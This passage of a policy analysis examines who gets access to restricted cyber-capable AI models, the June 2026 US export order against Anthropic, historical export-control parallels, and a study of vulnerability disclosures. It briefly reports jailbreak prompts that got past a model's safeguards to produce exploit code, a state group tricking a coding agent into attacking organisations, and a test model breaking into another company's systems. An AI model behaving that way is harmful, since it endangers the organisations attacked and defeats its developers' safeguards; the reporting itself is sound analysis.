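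The higher tiers require resources that many governments lack. A government that applies for Red Team Access must name its testing team and the team's leader, and supply professional certificates, public evidence of the team's work or a redacted test report. Background checks, devices under the organisation's control and limits on outgoing network traffic are compulsory. States without such a team, which need one most, could hire a security firm instead, but they would have to pay the firm and trust it with their systems. Anthropic accepts applications from firms that use Claude on behalf of customers, if the customers receive only finished results. OpenAI has run a comparable partner programme for security vendors since June, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026).

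Few organisations in poorer countries appeared to have access in June. The "more than 15" countries included amount to roughly one in twelve of the 193 members of the United Nations. India is the only developing country named in the press reports, which mention none in Africa or Latin America. Anthropic responds that most of the new organisations provide critical infrastructure to many other countries, and that it intends to extend access much further. The application form may have increased the range of countries since October, but neither company's programme rules include numbers by country.

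### Exclusion by ownership, and Washington's part

Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's verification process includes a test of nationality or ownership. Anthropic bans companies under Chinese control from becoming customers in the first place. It also excludes users in Russia. Because the ban depends on who controls a company, a Chinese-owned company in Singapore cannot use Claude, but a Singaporean-owned one can.

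The motive for the ban is clear, since Anthropic names China, Russia, Iran and North Korea among the states behind attacks on infrastructure. But the ban also affects third countries. A phone company in Africa may run its network on equipment from a Chinese maker that cannot use Mythos to search its own code. The maker can use Chinese models instead, and the phone company could apply to Anthropic for access and examine the equipment itself. But under a rule that favours vendors because their fixes protect everyone downstream, customers of barred vendors lose the main way they were supposed to benefit.

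The American government has also influenced the choice of users. In April the White House reportedly objected when Anthropic wanted to admit about 70 more companies. The June expansion was about twice that size and followed what Anthropic described as several weeks of close collaboration with the US government and others. The list of users is secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether the objection changed who got in.

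The US government's role has since become more formal. Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access with the US government, as CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* confirms. The systems this tier covers include power grids and, according to Help Net Security, government administrative networks. A foreign government that wanted to test its own networks with the least restricted model would therefore have to pass a review involving the US government. Anthropic says most operators of critical infrastructure do not need this tier.

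A source told Axios that OpenAI vets government and commercial applicants the same way (*OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product*, 2026). But some governments heard about the new cyber product sooner than others. In April, OpenAI briefed American federal agencies, state governments and the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

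### The case for a gate, and the question of who decides

Every additional user is another account that a criminal could steal and another employee who could misuse it. Suppose that each organisation has a 1% chance per year of letting this happen, independently of the others. The chance of at least one failure among *n* organisations is then

1 − 0.99^*n*

If each organisation independently had a 1% chance of having its account stolen, the chance of at least one theft would be about 39% for the 50 organisations of April and 87% for the 200 of June. The 1% is an assumption, not a measured figure, and security requirements are meant to lower it, but the total risk rises quickly with the number of organisations at any plausible rate. A stolen account is less harmful than a stolen model because the developer can close it. Anthropic therefore requires most participants to let it retain their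 data so that it can look for misuse.

The other benefit was that members could search and repair their code before attackers had a similar tool. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. OpenAI had come close within about a month of Glasswing's launch, but members kept their head start because OpenAI also restricted its model. Restricting access at one company protects defenders only while every other company with a comparable model does the same.

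Gated access also hinders some defenders. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* reports that some security researchers told TechCrunch the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the guardrails removed. In June, when Anthropic's programme had about 200 members, the company wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools.

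Another objection is that private companies decide who gets access. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes organisations lobbying Anthropic for two months to get Mythos Preview, and notes that selective access also lets the companies earn money from models they consider too risky to release openly. If a company allocates a vital tool badly, a legislature or court in its own country can step in, but a ministry abroad has no such recourse. A ministry whose application is rejected by Anthropic can reapply after seven days, and Anthropic can withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies.

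OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets the capability levels at which a model needs stronger protection, but The Next Web points out that it does not govern who gets access. For access decisions, OpenAI's help pages mention identity, risk, intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen the wider security ecosystem. The last criterion favours a vendor with customers in fifty countries over the national agency of one small state, much as Anthropic's 100 million figure did.

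These decisions were only partly private, because the US government had a role in the top tier. If the companies left the choice entirely to their home government, dependent states' access would probably be tied more closely to alliances. When Anthropic launched Glasswing, it suggested that an independent body of public and private organisations might eventually run such projects. Under the rules in force in early December, Anthropic still decided on access to the lower tiers itself and reviewed access to the top tier with the US government.

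## Access that can be withdrawn: export controls from chips to running models

An organisation that passes a developer's checks gets access to a model, but it cannot rely on that access if someone else can end it before the organisation finds a replacement. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had reportedly lost its new access to Mythos by 19 June 2026 because the US Commerce Department had ordered Anthropic to stop serving foreigners.

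The damage from a cut-off depends on how long the user goes without a model. If the user gets *W* days of warning and needs *R* days to replace the model, that gap is *R* − *W* days. American export controls began with chips, then extended to model weights (a model's parameters) and finally to a running service. Each extension made a sudden loss more likely. A country that can no longer buy chips can keep using those it has installed for years, and a company with a copy of a model's weights can keep running it, but the user of a remote service loses access as soon as the service stops.

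### Chips, then weights

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the American licensing system for goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. In October 2022 it began requiring licences for sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) recalls that the press paid little attention at the time. BIS tightened the rules several times over the next two years, still aiming mainly at China. The rules did not stop people abroad from sending requests to a model in an American data centre.

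On 13 January 2025, a week before it left office, the Biden administration issued its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, exporters would need a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world and to send the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would take about 3,200 years to perform that many, and ten thousand such chips would take about four months.

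Exceptions to the worldwide rule divided countries into three tiers. Eighteen allies could import chips with few limits, countries under an American arms embargo could get almost none, and all others could buy limited quantities. Poland, a member of both the European Union and NATO, was in the middle tier. Thompson Hine's *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing ICs* describes an exception for model weights held by companies headquartered in the United States or the favoured countries, and another for open-weight models. The controls also covered some weights that foreigners had trained on chips made with American technology, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. A state that trained its own model could therefore still have needed American permission to share it.

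The tiers never took full effect. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the framework. WilmerHale's *US Export Controls on AI Diffusion Officially Paused* reports that BIS would not enforce it and would write a replacement. Countries in the middle tier disliked the framework, but it separated allies from adversaries. Commerce made no such distinction when it restricted a running model a year later.

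### The executive order of 2 June

On 2 June 2026, the day Anthropic expanded Glasswing, President Trump signed an executive order on the most capable AI models. Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026) reports that he had postponed a nearly identical draft in late May. One change concerned how long the government could examine a model before other outsiders received it. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, the limit was 90 days in the draft and 30 in the signed text, and some in the industry had wanted 14.

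The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) directs officials to design a voluntary procedure. The National Security Agency (NSA), which both protects American government systems and spies on foreign ones, decides through classified tests whether a model's cyber abilities make it a "covered frontier model". The developer can then give the government early access and help choose the "trusted partners" that get the model next.

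Most of the order's practical help is for Americans. It directs officials to give federal agencies, local authorities and operators such as rural hospitals and community banks easier access to defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate. It also sets up a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes. Foreign users could benefit from those fixes, but the order has no equivalent programme to give foreign hospitals the tools.

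The order also includes a disclaimer that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing. Ten days later, Commerce imposed a licence requirement on two such models. The Internet Governance Project's *Colliding AI Governance Narratives* (2026) accuses the department of doing what the order had promised not to do. This criticism is fair politically but weaker legally. The disclaimer only barred officials from using that section as authority for a licensing system, and Commerce relied on older export law. Companies and foreign governments that had taken the disclaimer as a promise of voluntary oversight had overlooked the powers the government already claimed.

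### From the Amazon report to the shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Fable was available to the public with strong safeguards, while Mythos was restricted to a few Glasswing partners. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found prompts that got past some of Fable's safeguards. The model identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to officials, according to Reddie (2026) in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*.

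Accounts of what happened next conflict. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that the administration had asked Anthropic to repair the safeguards or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow problem that amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws in it.

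At 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an "is-informed" letter signed by the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. BIS uses these letters to impose a licence requirement on one company immediately, without the public consultation that a general rule needs. Anthropic now needed a licence to provide either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States.

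Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because the order also covered people such as a French engineer working in Chicago on a temporary visa. A business customer with a thousand employees would have had to check each one's immigration status. Within hours, Anthropic switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. The next day, an official confirmed to Bloomberg that Commerce had sent the letter (Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026)).

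The order, as Anthropic described it, named only the two new models, and some users still had the older Mythos Preview. On 19 June Constantin (2026), in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*, relayed a Bloomberg report that the industrial security company Dragos and the network equipment maker Cisco had kept the preview. Both are American, while ENISA was cut off. Defenders in the same programme therefore fared differently, though three organisations out of roughly 200 are too few to show a pattern.

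### The exemptions and the return

The shutdown of 12 June treated almost everyone alike, and the larger differences between countries came with the exemptions. On 26 June Lutnick wrote again to say that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to trusted partners listed in an annex and to their foreign employees. Anthropic's foreign staff also got access back. Anthropic described the partners as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. A German engineer could therefore use Mythos 5 at a listed American power company but not at a German one. Fable 5 stayed under the licence requirement.

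On the same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had given to the government. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) also reports that OpenAI did so at the government's request. OpenAI had good reason to agree, since it had just seen a competitor lose two products. Commerce could thus influence who received a model without sending a second letter.

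Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests and answers. By Anthropic's own measurements in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocked harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic offered the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power for joint research. It also offered to share its reports on attackers before publication. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* links the decision to these commitments.

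Fable 5 came back worldwide on 1 July, nineteen days after the shutdown, but Mythos 5, the version for defenders, returned more slowly outside the United States. Anthropic wrote on 30 June that it had restored Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations and was still working with the government to extend access to other partners, at home and abroad. On 1 July a European Commission spokesman said that the EU hoped to intensify talks about getting Mythos and could use OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in the meantime, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026).

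Axios adds that Commerce kept the power to withdraw access when it saw fit. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called Washington's approach volatile and said it undercut global safety. Some members of Congress wanted a more explicit power. In July, after an OpenAI model in testing had broken into another company's systems, a Democrat and a Republican introduced an "AI Kill Switch Act" (DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026)). The government's informal role also grew. By October it was taking part in Anthropic's reviews for the least restricted tier of access, which gave it a say before a foreign applicant received access.

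### When using a model counts as exporting it

Export law was written for things that cross borders, such as machines, programs and technical drawings. It also covers "deemed exports", so an engineer in California who shows controlled drawings to a Brazilian colleague in the same room is considered to have exported them to Brazil. In June, the Commerce Department treated a foreigner's use of a model as a similar release of technology.

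That was a new step. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that BIS had said in three advisory opinions, in 2009, 2011 and 2014, that using American software over the internet is not an export if the user receives neither the program's source code nor controlled technology. For example, an architect in Lagos who runs a design program on a server in Virginia receives only the drawings. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote use. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that legislators thought BIS lacked this power.

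*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) separates three things that Commerce might have meant its order to control: the model's weights, its dangerous answers, and any use of the running model. Weights fit export law best because they are the technology itself, but they never left Anthropic's servers, so a control on weights alone would have affected the company's foreign employees and hardly any customers. Dangerous answers are a harder case. Working attack code might count as controlled technology, but a ban on that basis would be justified only if Anthropic's filters failed to stop it. Anthropic understood the order in the third and broadest sense. Rozenshtein finds the legal framework plausible on its face but thinks it far from clear that remote use is an export.

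Commerce gave two legal grounds. One is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation against goods reaching the military intelligence services of particular countries, including China and Russia. The law firm Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities give the second ground a factual basis, but it knows of no precedent for using a regulation about particular countries to require licences for every foreigner.

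Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to have the order set aside. Commerce lifted the controls before a court had ruled on them, which left the legal question open. The letter can be read broadly, as allowing Commerce to restrict any American online service that finds software flaws, or narrowly, as a response to the unusual attack abilities of two models. A foreign hospital that buys such a service cannot know which reading will apply to it.

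### The case for the order, and its cost to allied defenders

Sacks described the Amazon technique as a way to get a working cyber weapon out of a consumer product. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) also reports a suspicion that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Officials had recent grounds for worry, because Anthropic had disclosed in November 2025 that a group working for the Chinese state had tricked its coding agent into attacking about thirty organisations, as Woodward and Rogoyski recount. The agent did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work.

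If officials believed that a hostile intelligence service could use Mythos, it made sense to cut off access first and investigate afterwards. A letter to the developer of a closed model takes effect the same day, while a general rule takes months to draft. Anthropic had said that it probably could not make any model impossible to trick.

The Amazon report alone is weak support for a worldwide ban, however. When Anthropic tested other models on the flaws that Fable had found, GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7 identified the same ones. Every model tested could reproduce the single exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. Anthropic had an interest in the result, but if its tests are right, an attacker who lost access to Fable could have done the same work with a competitor's product. Suspected Chinese access to Mythos would have been a better reason for a ban, but it would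 have justified investigating particular accounts before banning all foreigners.

Rozenshtein reports that the government had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable cyber abilities. The Pentagon had already blacklisted Anthropic in a separate dispute, and the Secretary of Defense, Pete Hegseth, celebrated the order. In *Donald Trump’s blocking of Anthropic is capricious and chaotic* (2026), *The Economist* suggested that the government might simply have wanted to punish the company. A dependent state can lose access because of a dispute it has no part in, between an American company and the US government.

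Over nineteen days, the order probably did little to weaken most allied defenders. Anthropic's older public models remained available and could still search code, and vendors normally get up to 135 days before Anthropic publishes the flaws it has reported to them. ENISA and others that lost a stronger model without warning had more reason to complain, because *W*, as defined above, was close to zero and nobody else sold an unrestricted equivalent. Organisations in the June expansion, accepted only ten days earlier, might also have lost the weeks they had set aside to learn the tool.

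Over the longer term, users abroad can no longer plan on continuous service. *America's audacious AI export move*, from the Swiss business school IMD, had already warned that "a flick of a switch in Washington" could cut off a dependent country. After June this was no longer hypothetical. CEPA's *Mythos Danger False Alarm* dismisses the ban as irrelevant to the real weaknesses of commercial software, but calls the doubts about American reliability justified. A hospital network that relies on one American model to find software flaws must now pay to keep a second tool ready, with staff who know how to use it, even if Washington never repeats the order.

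Washington may lose business and goodwill as well. In *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes*, Kerry (2026), a former acting commerce secretary, argues that the order undermined the administration's own plan to export American AI. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's commissioner for technology, called the order another wake-up call for Europe. Yet in late June, while the restrictions were still in force, the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, an American-led agreement on AI supply chains. They wanted to keep American technology while reducing the harm from losing it, but how much they can reduce that harm depends on what they can build or run themselves.

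### Cutting others off and watching their traffic

In 2019 the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman gave a general account of this kind of power in *Weaponized Interdependence*. They argue that new users of international networks join the hubs that already have the most connections, so payments, data and other exchanges end up passing through a few places. A state with legal authority over a hub can deny others the use of it, which they call the chokepoint effect, or collect information about what passes through it, which they call the panopticon effect.

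Their main example is SWIFT, a Belgian company whose messaging system banks use to arrange international payments. After the September 2001 attacks, the United States obtained SWIFT records to trace terrorist groups' money. In 2012, under American and European pressure, SWIFT cut off many Iranian banks, which made it much harder for Iran to be paid for its oil.

Frontier AI has similar hubs in the few American companies that sell access to the strongest models. The events of June showed that Washington can use one of them as a chokepoint, but they are weaker evidence that it is coercing other governments. The United States cut off Iranian banks to demand changes in Iranian policy, whereas the publicly reported demands in June were on Anthropic. The measure hurt foreign users but was not designed to extract anything from their governments. Even so, as the Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the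 Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* argues, governments now know that the United States could withhold access at will, and that knowledge may affect negotiations even if nobody mentions it.

Watching traffic could matter even more in cybersecurity. A ministry that wants a remote model to search its tax system for vulnerabilities has to send the source code to the company that runs the model. The company's servers then hold both the code and a list of its vulnerabilities. Anthropic kept data from Fable users for 30 days to look for misuse, and in June it promised to share its findings about attackers with the US government. This is not evidence that American agencies read foreign customers' code, but a government that uses the service has to trust both the company and the country whose courts and agencies can give the company orders.

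European governments were in this position in 2013, when documents leaked by Edward Snowden revealed how the NSA collected data from American internet companies. Kerry, who was in office at the time, writes that the first reports wrongly described the NSA as having direct access to the companies' servers, but that distrust persisted after the United States added safeguards. Europe's highest court has since struck down two agreements on transferring personal data across the Atlantic.

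Using a hub to deny access undermines its use for surveillance. Once the United States cuts off a foreign user, that user's traffic goes elsewhere and American agencies can no longer learn from it. Frequent cut-offs would also drive away other customers, weakening the dominance that makes the chokepoint effective. The United States therefore has a reason for restraint, though a weak one when officials believe an attack is imminent.

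### Encryption: a control that leaked

From the 1970s to the 1990s, the American government treated strong encryption, which scrambles messages so that outsiders cannot read them, much like a weapon. Companies that wanted to sell abroad often had to weaken their products. The export versions of early web browsers used 40-bit keys, which have about 1.1 trillion possible combinations. In 1995 a researcher in France broke one such key in eight days by trying combinations until he found the right one.

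The controls failed because the mathematics was public and the programs were small. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, wrote an encryption program called PGP that spread abroad through the internet in 1991. Investigators pursued him for about three years and then dropped the case. His supporters printed the source code as a book, which could be exported legally, and volunteers in Europe scanned it back into a computer. The US government relaxed most of the rules in 2000.

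Some of the damage to defenders came much later. Many programs still contained the weak export mode long after anyone needed it, and in 2015 researchers showed that attackers could force browsers and websites to fall back on it. The restriction was meant to keep foreigners less secure, but American websites were also at risk.

The comparison with encryption fails for closed models. PGP fitted on a floppy disk, and once a copy was in Europe, no American official could delete it. Mythos stays on servers that its developer controls, so an order to stop serving it takes effect within hours. Encryption is a better guide to what would happen if the United States tried to restrict open-weight models after their release. It also suggests that controlling one model is different from controlling what that model can do. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that export controls cannot stop frontier AI from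 spreading, and the tests of Kimi K2.7 support their argument, but only for the Amazon findings. The United States can cut an ally off from the best American tool while the ally's attackers find a substitute.

### GPS: a restriction that outlived its removal

The American military built the Global Positioning System (GPS) and for years deliberately degraded the civilian signal. A civilian receiver might be wrong by 100 metres, while American forces could use an accurate signal. President Clinton ended the practice in May 2000, and civilian errors fell to roughly 10 metres.

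European governments went ahead with their own satellites anyway. They agreed to fund the Galileo system in 2002 and opened its first services in 2016. They were concerned about the blurred signal, but also that a foreign military still controlled a system on which European aircraft, telephone networks and banks increasingly depended. In 2007 the United States announced that its next generation of satellites would not have the blurring feature, which was a stronger assurance than a promise not to use it.

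On 30 June 2026, as in May 2000, Washington ended a restriction but kept control of the system. If European governments respond as they did in 2000, they will keep looking for an alternative even though the order has been lifted.

But a satellite system is easier to copy than a frontier model. A satellite signal does much the same job for decades, so Europe could spend more than a decade and billions of euros matching a system that had barely changed. A frontier model falls behind its competitors within months. If a country took as long to match Mythos Preview, attackers would long since have moved on to better models. Every request to a model also takes computing power, while an unlimited number of receivers can use a satellite signal at no extra cost.

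### COCOM and Wassenaar: controls among allies

During the Cold War the United States and its allies aligned their export restrictions through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (COCOM), which began work around 1950. The members agreed on lists of technology to keep from the Soviet Union and its partners, and each could veto exceptions. Some restricted technology still got through. In the early 1980s, for example, a subsidiary of the Japanese company Toshiba secretly sold the Soviet Union machine tools that could make quieter submarine propellers. But the controls made advanced equipment slower and more expensive for the Soviet Union to get.

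Washington consulted its allies on COCOM's restrictions against adversaries, but the June order restricted the allies themselves without consultation. The difference comes from who makes the technology. Washington needed Japan, West Germany and others in COCOM because their companies made many of the same machines and could have sold them to Moscow. No ally makes a substitute for the leading American models, so Washington can control access to them on its own. Allies have more influence over chips because a Dutch company makes the most advanced machines for printing them.

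The Wassenaar Arrangement replaced COCOM in 1996. Its 42 members include Russia but not China. They agree on common control lists, but each government decides which exports to license, and no member can veto another's sale. In 2013 they added tools for breaking into computers to the lists. Security researchers objected that the broad wording might require them to get a licence before sending details of a flaw to a foreign vendor. In 2017 the members exempted the disclosure of vulnerabilities and the response to attacks.

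A rule aimed at attackers had also covered defenders, because both exchange the same technical information. The June order did the same on a larger scale, though Commerce corrected it within weeks because it could act alone. Wassenaar's slow procedure would have given defenders time to object before the rule took effect. Omran Sharaf, a senior official from the United Arab Emirates, asked for something similar when he told Axios that trusted partners should help set common standards rather than simply have controls imposed on them.

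The Wassenaar Arrangement would need changes before it could cover running models. Its lists cover goods, software and technology that a government can stop at the border, whereas requests to a model cross borders millions of times a day. It also works by consensus, so Russia can block new entries, and its rules do not bind China.

### China's version of the lever

Woodward and Rogoyski examine only an American case in detail, but they write that both producer states have shown the will to use their power over foreign access. China has its own export licensing system. In 2020 it added technology for personalised recommendations to its list of restricted exports, which gave Beijing a say in any sale of the video app TikTok. In April 2025 it required licences for several rare-earth metals and the magnets made from them, and some foreign carmakers had to halt production within weeks.

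Chinese developers run closed services too, and Beijing could order them to refuse foreign users. A ministry that left an American service for a Chinese one would depend on Beijing instead, which might also be able to see the ministry's code. The Stimson Center still expects some countries to turn to Chinese AI if they cannot count on American AI.

China has less power to withdraw access to open-weight models. If a ministry has downloaded Kimi K3 and has the computers to run it, neither Moonshot AI nor the Chinese government can switch it off. Beijing could still tell developers to keep their next models closed. The ministry could then keep using Kimi K3 indefinitely, but the model would fall further behind the newest ones each month.

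## What access was worth to its holders, and what reached everyone else

A ministry without access to a model, whether it lost access or never had it, goes without whatever the model would have added to its security. Mosk, of Queen Mary University of London, tried to measure how much Mythos Preview added for its first users. He counted the vulnerabilities that software firms disclosed between October 2025 and September 2026, the six months before and the six months after Anthropic launched Project Glasswing.

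Counting disclosed flaws can help measure security. The flaws were already in the code, and a vendor normally publishes each one together with its fix, so more disclosures usually mean that the vendor has found and repaired more of its old mistakes.

### Comparing firms with and without the model

The average Glasswing firm disclosed about 29 flaws a month before the launch and about 116 a month afterwards. Mythos Preview may not have caused the whole rise, because public AI models were also improving and more people were looking for flaws.

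Difference-in-differences separates the effect of a change from everything else that happened at the time by using a comparison group that went through the same months without the change. Mosk uses Chinese firms, which Anthropic's ban kept out of Glasswing throughout. Together, the Chinese firms went from about 157 disclosures a month to about 193, a rise of 23%. If disclosures from the Glasswing firms had also risen by 23%, each firm would have reached about 36 a month. They each reached 116, 3.2 times as many, and that factor is the method's estimate of the effect of access.

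The method assumes that the two groups would have grown at the same rate without the model. Nobody can test this directly, but Mosk finds no significant difference between their trends in the months before the first firms began using the model.

His main calculation makes the same comparison firm by firm, for 13 Glasswing firms (the twelve launch partners and IBM, which joined in May) and 267 Chinese ones:

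*log(1 + Nᵢₜ) = αᵢ + δₜ + β · Accessᵢₜ + εᵢₜ*

*Nᵢₜ* is the number of flaws that firm *i* disclosed in month *t*. *αᵢ* stands for the firm's usual level, *δₜ* for whatever affected all firms that month, and *εᵢₜ* for chance. *Access* is 1 once a firm has the model and 0 otherwise, so *β* measures the effect of having it. With logarithms, a rise from 100 to 200 counts the same as a rise from 10 to 20. Adding 1 keeps months without disclosures in the calculation, because zero has no logarithm.

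Mosk estimates *β* at 0.784, which means that access multiplied disclosures by about 2.19 (*e*^0.784). That is an increase of about 120%, or 36 extra flaws per firm each month. The factor is smaller than the 3.2 above because this estimate gives every firm equal weight, however many flaws it publishes. Microsoft went from about 100 disclosures a month before the launch to 592 a month between June and September, and Google went from 70 to 671. The Linux Foundation's monthly count hardly changed, and JPMorganChase published no flaws in either period.

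The additional flaws included serious ones. Disclosures of high-impact flaws, meaning those that allow more damage than the median flaw, rose by about 150%. Disclosures of flaws that an attacker can exploit over a network without a login roughly doubled. The firms also disclosed more flaws that no automatic test can confirm, such as missing permission checks.

The median time between reserving a CVE number and publishing the flaw fell from 75 days to 22, and flaws credited to a firm's own staff rose from about 4 a month to 32, so the firms were not simply clearing out old reports.

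Flaws did not take measurably longer to fix. The Zero Day Initiative, a programme that passes outside researchers' findings to vendors, records when it reported each flaw and when the vendor shipped a fix. Mosk's figures rule out a slowdown of more than about 13% for Glasswing firms. The model may have helped with repairs too, since Anthropic wrote in June that many partners were using it to write patches. But the initiative's records cover only published flaws that vendors have fixed, so they would not show a growing backlog of unfixed ones.

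### How much the estimate depends on the comparison

The estimated size of the effect depends on the comparison group and the method. The table gives Mosk's main variants, with approximate 95% ranges calculated from his standard errors.

| Comparison | Estimate of *β* | Change in disclosures | Approximate range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 267 Chinese firms, to September | 0.784 | +119% | +46% to +228% |
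| The same, giving more weight to firms with more flaws | 1.136 | +211% | +75% to +454% |
| The same, allowing separately for Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.486 | +63% | +3% to +158% |
| Chinese firms, with an invented launch in April 2025 | −0.034 | −3% | −21% to +18% |
| 26 large non-Chinese firms, to May | 0.339 | +40% | −5% to +107% |

The method found no effect for the invented launch. An effect in a year when nothing happened would have meant that it was detecting something other than the model. Leaving out any single Glasswing firm also makes little difference. But ranges like these can be too narrow when only 13 firms have access, so Mosk estimated the effect for each firm separately and tested the average. If access had no effect, an average this large would occur about 0.2% of the time.

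The Chinese firms are an imperfect comparison group. They disclose under a law that sends their flaws to the state, although Mosk finds no sign that China tightened its rules around the launch. They are also much smaller, publishing about 0.6 flaws a month on average, and five companies, mostly makers of routers and other network equipment, accounted for two-thirds of the total. With counts this small, adding 1 before taking the logarithm hides some of the growth. A firm that doubles from 0.5 to 1 flaw a month rises by 0.29 on this scale, compared with 0.69 if the 1 were not added. This may understate the Chinese group's growth and so exaggerate the effect of access. When Mosk keeps only the 27 Chinese firms that he identified by name, the estimate falls to about 90%.

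The comparison with 26 large non-Chinese firms is more informative for most dependent states. Firms such as Oracle, SAP and Intel could use the best public American models, so this comparison comes closer to measuring what Mythos Preview added to tools that anyone outside the barred countries could buy. The estimate is about 40%. Its range includes zero, but in the firm-by-firm test, such a result would occur by chance about 3% of the time.

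That figure may be too low. The comparison has to end in May because some of the 26 may have joined Glasswing in June, but many flaws found in April were still secret in May. The effect measured against Chinese firms was also smaller in the first two months and grew later. Some of the 26 may also have had the model from the start, since Anthropic gave it to more than 40 unnamed organisations at the launch. Anthropic wrote in May that one of the 26, the internet company Cloudflare, had found 2,000 bugs with it. Cloudflare published no CVEs in April or May, so it did not distort the result, but other early users among the 26 could have.

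Chinese firms also could not use Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February. When Mosk accounts for Opus separately, the effect of Mythos Preview falls to 63%. The two effects are hard to separate because the launch partners were already using Mythos Preview in March, a month the calculation assigns to Opus.

A deeper difficulty is that Anthropic had promised the Glasswing firms up to $100 million in credits as well as access to the model. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) suggests that earlier models could have found many of the same flaws if someone had paid for as much searching. One piece of evidence comes from curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms, and curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model did better than earlier tools.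 Epoch AI still considers Mythos Preview far ahead at writing exploits and better at separating real flaws from false ones, which saves people time.

Mosk's figures also show that outside researchers, who had no access to the model, tripled their reports to Glasswing firms, from about 18 per firm each month to 54. Epoch AI (2026) adds that OpenAI was running a similar programme for trusted defenders. Access probably still helped, since the number of flaws found by the firms' own staff rose eightfold. But that gain came from the model, money and attention together, and a state without the model could still obtain the other two.

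### A smaller share of exploited flaws

Mosk reports that before the launch, attackers exploited about 1.4% of the Glasswing firms' flaws within a month of publication. After the launch, that share fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to Chinese firms, to about 0.5%.

It would be easy to read this as a fall in attacks. But a share also falls when the total grows. Suppose that a group of firms publishes 1,000 flaws and attackers exploit 14 of them, or 1.4%. The firms then publish another 1,200 that no attacker uses. Attackers still exploit 14 flaws, but now out of 2,200:

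*1.4% ÷ 2.2 ≈ 0.64%*

Growth in disclosures alone would thus produce most of the fall from 1.4% to 0.5%. The remaining gap is far smaller than the margin of error, which is about 0.85 points either way. The factor of 2.2 is also probably too low, because it weights firms equally, while the exploited share weights flaws equally. Counted by flaw, disclosures rose by a factor of about 3.1 relative to Chinese firms. That would lower the share from 1.4% to 0.45%, so growth in disclosures could explain the entire fall.

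The number of exploited flaws supports this reading. Both before and after the launch, the Glasswing firms together published about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months. That number also did not change relative to the 26 large non-Chinese firms. The counts are small, however, and according to Mosk they rule out a doubling of attacks but not a moderate rise or fall.

The evidence on zero-days (here, flaws that attackers were already using when they became public) has the same weakness and another. The zero-day share fell by about 70% relative to Chinese firms. But vendors often learn of a zero-day because someone detected an attack, whereas a model that reads code finds flaws whether or not anyone is using them. Adding many flaws found by a model lowers the share of zero-days almost automatically.

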